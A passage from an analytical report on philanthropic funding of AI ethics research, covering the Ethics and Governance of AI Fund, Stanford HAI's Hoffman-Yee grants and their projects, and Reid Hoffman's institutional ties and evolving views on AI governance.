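The affair shows how closely the Fund's donors and recipients were connected. Hoffman donated to the Fund and advised the Media Lab, which received about a quarter of the Fund's grants. Ito ran the Lab and sat on the board of the Knight Foundation, which also donated to the Fund, until he resigned in 2019. The writer Anand Giridharadas, who served with Hoffman on the jury for a Media Lab award, told The Daily Beast that when he asked about Ito's conduct, Hoffman was the one who answered.

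In February 2017 Gregory Morgan, MIT's former general counsel, wrote that a gift was too large if a reasonable person might doubt the recipient's ability to "exercise judgment independent from the donor". He was writing about Epstein, but the test is sensible for any donor. The Fund gave the Media Lab about $3.1 million a year for two years. That was small for MIT, which received more than $600 million in donations in its 2019 financial year, but probably a lot for Ito's AI ethics group.

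The main text of the evaluation by Etulain and colleagues does not mention the scandal, which is a notable gap because Ito had helped to lead the programme. But the scandal does not explain why the Media Lab had a year less funding than Berkman Klein, because the Lab's last grant was for 2018.

### Donors as a counterweight to industry

Etulain and colleagues suggest that donors can offset commercial incentives by supporting universities and civil society groups, though they acknowledge that philanthropy will never match what industry and governments spend on AI. The Fund was small even compared with what companies spent on AI ethics. In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million to one AI ethics centre in Munich, about a third of what the Fund granted in its lifetime. Two months later Amazon and the US National Science Foundation co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

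By 2026 the gap was far wider. OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that its non-profit foundation would commit an initial $25 billion to health research and protection against the risks of AI. This is more than 1,000 times the Fund's $23 million, although it is a pledge and part of it is for medicine.

With $23 million, the Fund could not match what companies spent, so its value as a counterweight depended on paying for work that they would not. The clearest example is the ACLU's campaign against the use of face recognition, which companies selling the technology had little reason to finance. Donors whose wealth comes from technology can make such grants, as Hoffman and Omidyar did through the Fund. But outsiders cannot judge their independence without knowing who chose the grants and which proposals were turned down, and the Fund published neither.

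## Stanford's AI institute and Hoffman's other institutional ties

After the Fund, Hoffman continued to support university AI research at Stanford, where he had less say over grants, at least formally. He had been one of the Fund's eight principals. At Stanford he chaired an advisory council and, with Michelle Yee, funded a grant programme for which university committees choose the projects.

### What Stanford HAI does

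The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) opened on 18 March 2019. Its first co-directors were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and former Google vice president, and John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. About 200 faculty members had already agreed to give it some of their time, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). The founders wanted AI research to draw on human intelligence, consider AI's effects on society, and produce tools that help people rather than replace them. From the start, its work was therefore broader than the Fund's, which was devoted entirely to ethics and governance.

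Some of the institute's research examines AI systems built by others. Its Center for Research on Foundation Models tests large models for safety and scores their developers on transparency. According to Stanford HAI's *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI*, Daniel Ho, a law professor and senior fellow, found that flaws in how an algorithm picked returns made the IRS three to five times more likely to audit Black taxpayers. The institute also helped develop ethics lessons for Stanford's core computer science courses, and other universities can use the lessons for free.

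Stanford HAI's policy work consists largely of training and advising officials. In the 2024–25 academic year, it taught 25 congressional staff and 44 California state government staff at "boot camps" on AI. Its researchers also contributed to a report on advanced AI requested by California's governor. HAI's 2025 annual report describes the California report as a reference point in the debates that led to SB-53, the state's first significant law on the most advanced models.

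The institute took in $36.2 million that year, 83.5% of it from "gifts and other income". Its corporate members include Accenture and IBM, and member fees and gifts helped pay for more than 50 new research projects.

In 2026 Stanford HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, a university programme that runs a supercomputer for researchers, and the combined institute kept the HAI name. It now divides its research among scientific discovery, education, and AI's effects on society, according to its *About* page.

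### Hoffman and the advisory council

Hoffman was the council's first chair. The other members named at the launch were the investor Jim Breyer, Marissa Mayer and Jerry Yang of Yahoo, former IBM chief executive Sam Palmisano, and Eric Schmidt of Google. All six had made their careers working at technology companies or investing in them. Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, which the Fund had supported, also spoke at the launch. She doubted that the private sector could regulate AI as it spread.

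Stanford HAI names the council's chairs on its website but does not describe their powers. University councils of this kind usually advise the director, make introductions and help raise money. They do not normally appoint professors or approve research. At Stanford HAI, faculty directors run the institute, and review committees choose which proposals to fund. A chair who is also a major donor can still have influence, because a director has good reason to listen, but there is no public evidence that Hoffman used the position to steer research.

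He does not seem to have explained publicly why he took the post. The closest he came was in an October 2021 statement about the grants, when he said that companies were increasingly using AI and that this left a gap for "complementary work in academia" with public benefits that business would not provide.

Stanford HAI (2021) still described Hoffman as chair when it published that statement. Li and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, now co-chair the council. The institute gives no date for the change, but Li was still a co-director of the institute in 2024–25, so she probably became co-chair of the council in 2026, when James Landay became the institute's sole director.

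It is unclear whether Hoffman is still a member. His profile on the institute's website listed him under the advisory council in May 2026, but it still described his 2018 book *Blitzscaling* as new.

### How the Hoffman-Yee grants work

Stanford HAI launched the Hoffman-Yee grants in 2020. Landay, who oversaw the institute's grants before he became director, told ITPro that the Hoffman-Yee grants were for "bold ideas that still need to be proven". If the early work succeeded, teams could look for more traditional funding (*How Stanford University is putting humans at the centre of AI*).

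The institute has not disclosed the size of Hoffman and Yee's gift. In 2021 it called their contribution "foundational support", so other money may also have gone into the programme. The sums below are what the programme awarded, which may differ from what the couple gave.

Only Stanford faculty can lead a project. For the 2026 round, teams first sent a two-page letter explaining the problem, their approach, the risks and the likely cost. A review committee then invited some of them to submit full proposals. Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* lists criteria including boldness, collaboration across disciplines, and the training of future researchers. Reviewers also considered whether existing funders would typically support the work.

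Finalists in the 2024 round also went through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel looks for ways a project might harm society. University ethics boards usually focus on a study's participants, so this review can catch risks those boards would miss.

Winners receive up to $500,000 for the first year. They then compete for up to $2 million more over the next two years, by presenting their results at a public symposium, submitting a progress report and answering a selection committee's questions in private.

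| Round | First-year awards | Teams funded further | Further funding per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 teams, about $3 million | 4, in 2021 | $1 million to $2 million |
| 2022 | 6 teams, $2.75 million | 4, in 2023 | up to $2 million |
| 2024 | 6 teams, $3 million | 5, in 2025 | up to $2 million |
| 2026 | 7 teams, $3.5 million | not yet decided | up to $2 million |

By December 2025 the programme had distributed $27.6 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* (2025). The seven awards announced in November 2026 bring the total to about $31.1 million, a third more than the Fund granted to all its recipients. In the 2025 financial year the programme accounted for $3 million of the institute's $5.7 million in research grants.

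The totals also suggest that teams do not always get the maximum. The programme had awarded $17.75 million by November 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Four Research Teams Awarded New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding* (2023). After that and the $3 million from 2024, about $6.9 million remains for the five teams that received further funding in 2025, less than the advertised maximum of $10 million.

In 2024, six of 39 interested Stanford teams (15%) won Hoffman-Yee grants, compared with 1.4% of applicants to the Fund's worldwide Open Challenge. The Hoffman-Yee grants are more orderly than the Fund's network grants, with published criteria and a review at each stage, but all the money stays at one rich university.

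### Police cameras and a model of DNA

One of the 2024 grants went to a team led by the social psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, who wanted to use police body camera footage to study how officers treat the public. Police forces record a great deal of footage but rarely examine it because watching it takes too long.

The team planned to collect recordings of routine traffic stops from four law enforcement agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area and analyse them with large language models and other AI tools. It would then use the results to evaluate a statewide legal measure on traffic stops and a national de-escalation training course, both intended to improve police conduct (Stanford HAI, 2024).

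After a year the researchers had assembled one of the largest research collections of police footage. They can use it to follow the same officers over time and compare types of encounter. Eberhardt said the first findings showed "the potential of our approach", but the institute's progress report gives no figures for either the legal measure or the training. It is too early to say whether the project has improved policing. Even if the team finds that the training works, the result may not apply to police forces unwilling to share their recordings.

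The Evo project, funded in the same round, builds AI for biology. Its models learn from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter in a sequence. Researchers can give a model a normal gene and a mutated version and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. If the mutated version is much less probable, the mutation may well be harmful.

The team trained its second model, Evo 2, on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. According to Stanford HAI, the model accurately predicts the effects of genetic variations without extra training for each task. The researchers published the model, its code and its training data, so other scientists can check and build on their work.

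Brian Hie, one of the team's leaders, said the grant had largely "kickstarted" the project and that the project would not have been possible without it. That probably overstates the grant's role, since the team had already started developing Evo, according to the institute's 2024 announcement. Hie was also speaking in an article published by his funder. But the grant did help pay for a result other researchers can use, and the evidence for this is stronger than for most of the Fund's academic projects.

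### How much of the programme concerns governance

Stanford HAI's announcements from 2021, 2022 and 2024 describe 16 of the first 18 projects. Three of them deal directly with the governance of AI or its effects on society:

- a 2022 project on social media algorithms that would promote values such as less political division, instead of only what holds each user's attention
- a 2022 project to improve large AI models while dealing with privacy, intellectual property and other social concerns
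- a 2024 project on the legal and ethical principles for building the datasets that train AI

That is 19% of the 16. The other 13 mainly build AI or apply it to something else, such as walking aids, refugee settlement or the study of historical texts. Some projects are hard to classify. A 2022 project aimed to make medical risk scores explainable and fair, and counting it would raise the governance share to 25%. The police project applies AI to a question of public accountability but does not study how to govern AI itself.

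Both governance projects from 2022 won further funding. The 2024 governance project was the only project in its round that did not, and the institute has not explained why. For 2026, the institute said it was particularly interested in scientific discovery, education and robotics, though projects on AI's effects on society were still eligible. Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants* describes the seven winners as working across medicine, science, law and education.

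The programme that bears Hoffman's name therefore mostly advances AI, whereas the Fund mostly examined AI's consequences. This focus reflects the institute's broad aims, and there is no sign that Hoffman asked for it. But it makes the programme's $31.1 million a poor measure of his support for governance research. If the 19% share also applies to the money, about $6 million went to that research, less than his $9 million pro rata share of the Fund's grants.

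### OpenAI and the AI Ethics Council

OpenAI named Hoffman among its donors when it launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. He later served on its board and left in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with his and Greylock's investments in AI companies. By then he had co-founded a competitor, Inflection AI.

He still has a financial interest in the industry. *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, from Masters of Scale, the podcast series he hosts, describes him as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He could gain from rules that favour those companies, whatever his reasons for supporting them.

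Hoffman also joined the AI Ethics Council, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, founded in December 2023 with John Hope Bryant, who runs the financial education charity Operation HOPE. Hoffman is not known to have donated to the council. Its founding members included the presidents of three historically Black colleges and the civil rights leader Andrew Young.

According to Bryant Group Ventures, the council planned to write guidelines that would give underrepresented communities a voice in how AI develops. Its membership is far broader than Stanford HAI's first advisory council. But it can only advise, and one of its founders runs a company that the guidelines would affect.

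### Hoffman's current view of AI governance

In early 2025 Hoffman called himself a "bloomer", someone who wants to understand and manage AI's risks while pursuing its benefits. He keeps that position in *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026), an essay published on 16 September, but gives more weight to the dangers. He writes that there is "genuine existential risk", meaning that AI could cause human extinction, and that many experts are debating it in good faith.

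Hoffman rejects two positions he considers extreme. Accelerationists want to build AI as fast as possible so that America stays ahead of China. Hoffman objects that they expect other people to bear the harm, and have little to offer a worker who loses a job in 2027 beyond a promise of later abundance. Decelerationists want to halt all development until people understand what they are building. He thinks a moratorium would need more global cooperation than exists, and that without that cooperation power would pass to less accountable countries and companies.

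Hoffman supports some restraint. He praises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow advances in the most powerful models and place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and he welcomes Altman's agreement that both are needed. But he says a plan for sharing the gains is missing. He argues that if companies and governments can negotiate over safety, they can also negotiate over how AI will improve ordinary people's lives.

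Data centres are his main example. He thinks the communities that will live beside one should decide whether it gets built, and that local governments should bargain in public for benefits in return. He writes that people are right to reject a deal that combines a thirty-year tax break with secrecy and higher electricity bills.

In April, Hoffman told an interviewer that rising electricity costs had "no correlation with the data centers", according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026). But in September he criticised accelerationists for making the same argument, and said data centres had raised costs by 20% in places like New Jersey.

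The essay shares the Fund's broad aim of limiting harm without stopping innovation. But in 2017 Hoffman worried mainly about opaque AI decisions and looked to researchers for answers. He now puts more emphasis on jobs, household bills and competition with China, and on bargaining between companies and governments. He also discusses existential risk, which was marginal to the Fund's grants.

One objection to Hoffman's approach is that it assumes companies will build advanced AI and lets the public negotiate only over the terms. When Fortune (2025) asked him about the idea that everyone should decide whether it gets built, he answered that he had "never seen it happen" with any technology. He said that people have a right to offer new products and others have a right to adopt them, so in general the market can choose. He accepted that this was harder to defend for cigarettes or opioids. In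 his view, AI was going to be built, and the task was to steer it.

This is largely right as a description of how technologies have spread, but it is weaker as a justification, because many of the people AI affects are not its customers. A defendant does not choose the risk score that a judge sees, and nobody can opt out of an extinction risk by declining to buy a product. Hoffman's own proposal for data centres gives such people a say by letting neighbours refuse a project whether or not they use AI. He does not extend that right to the development of the most powerful models, where he thinks one country's refusal would only leave the work to others.
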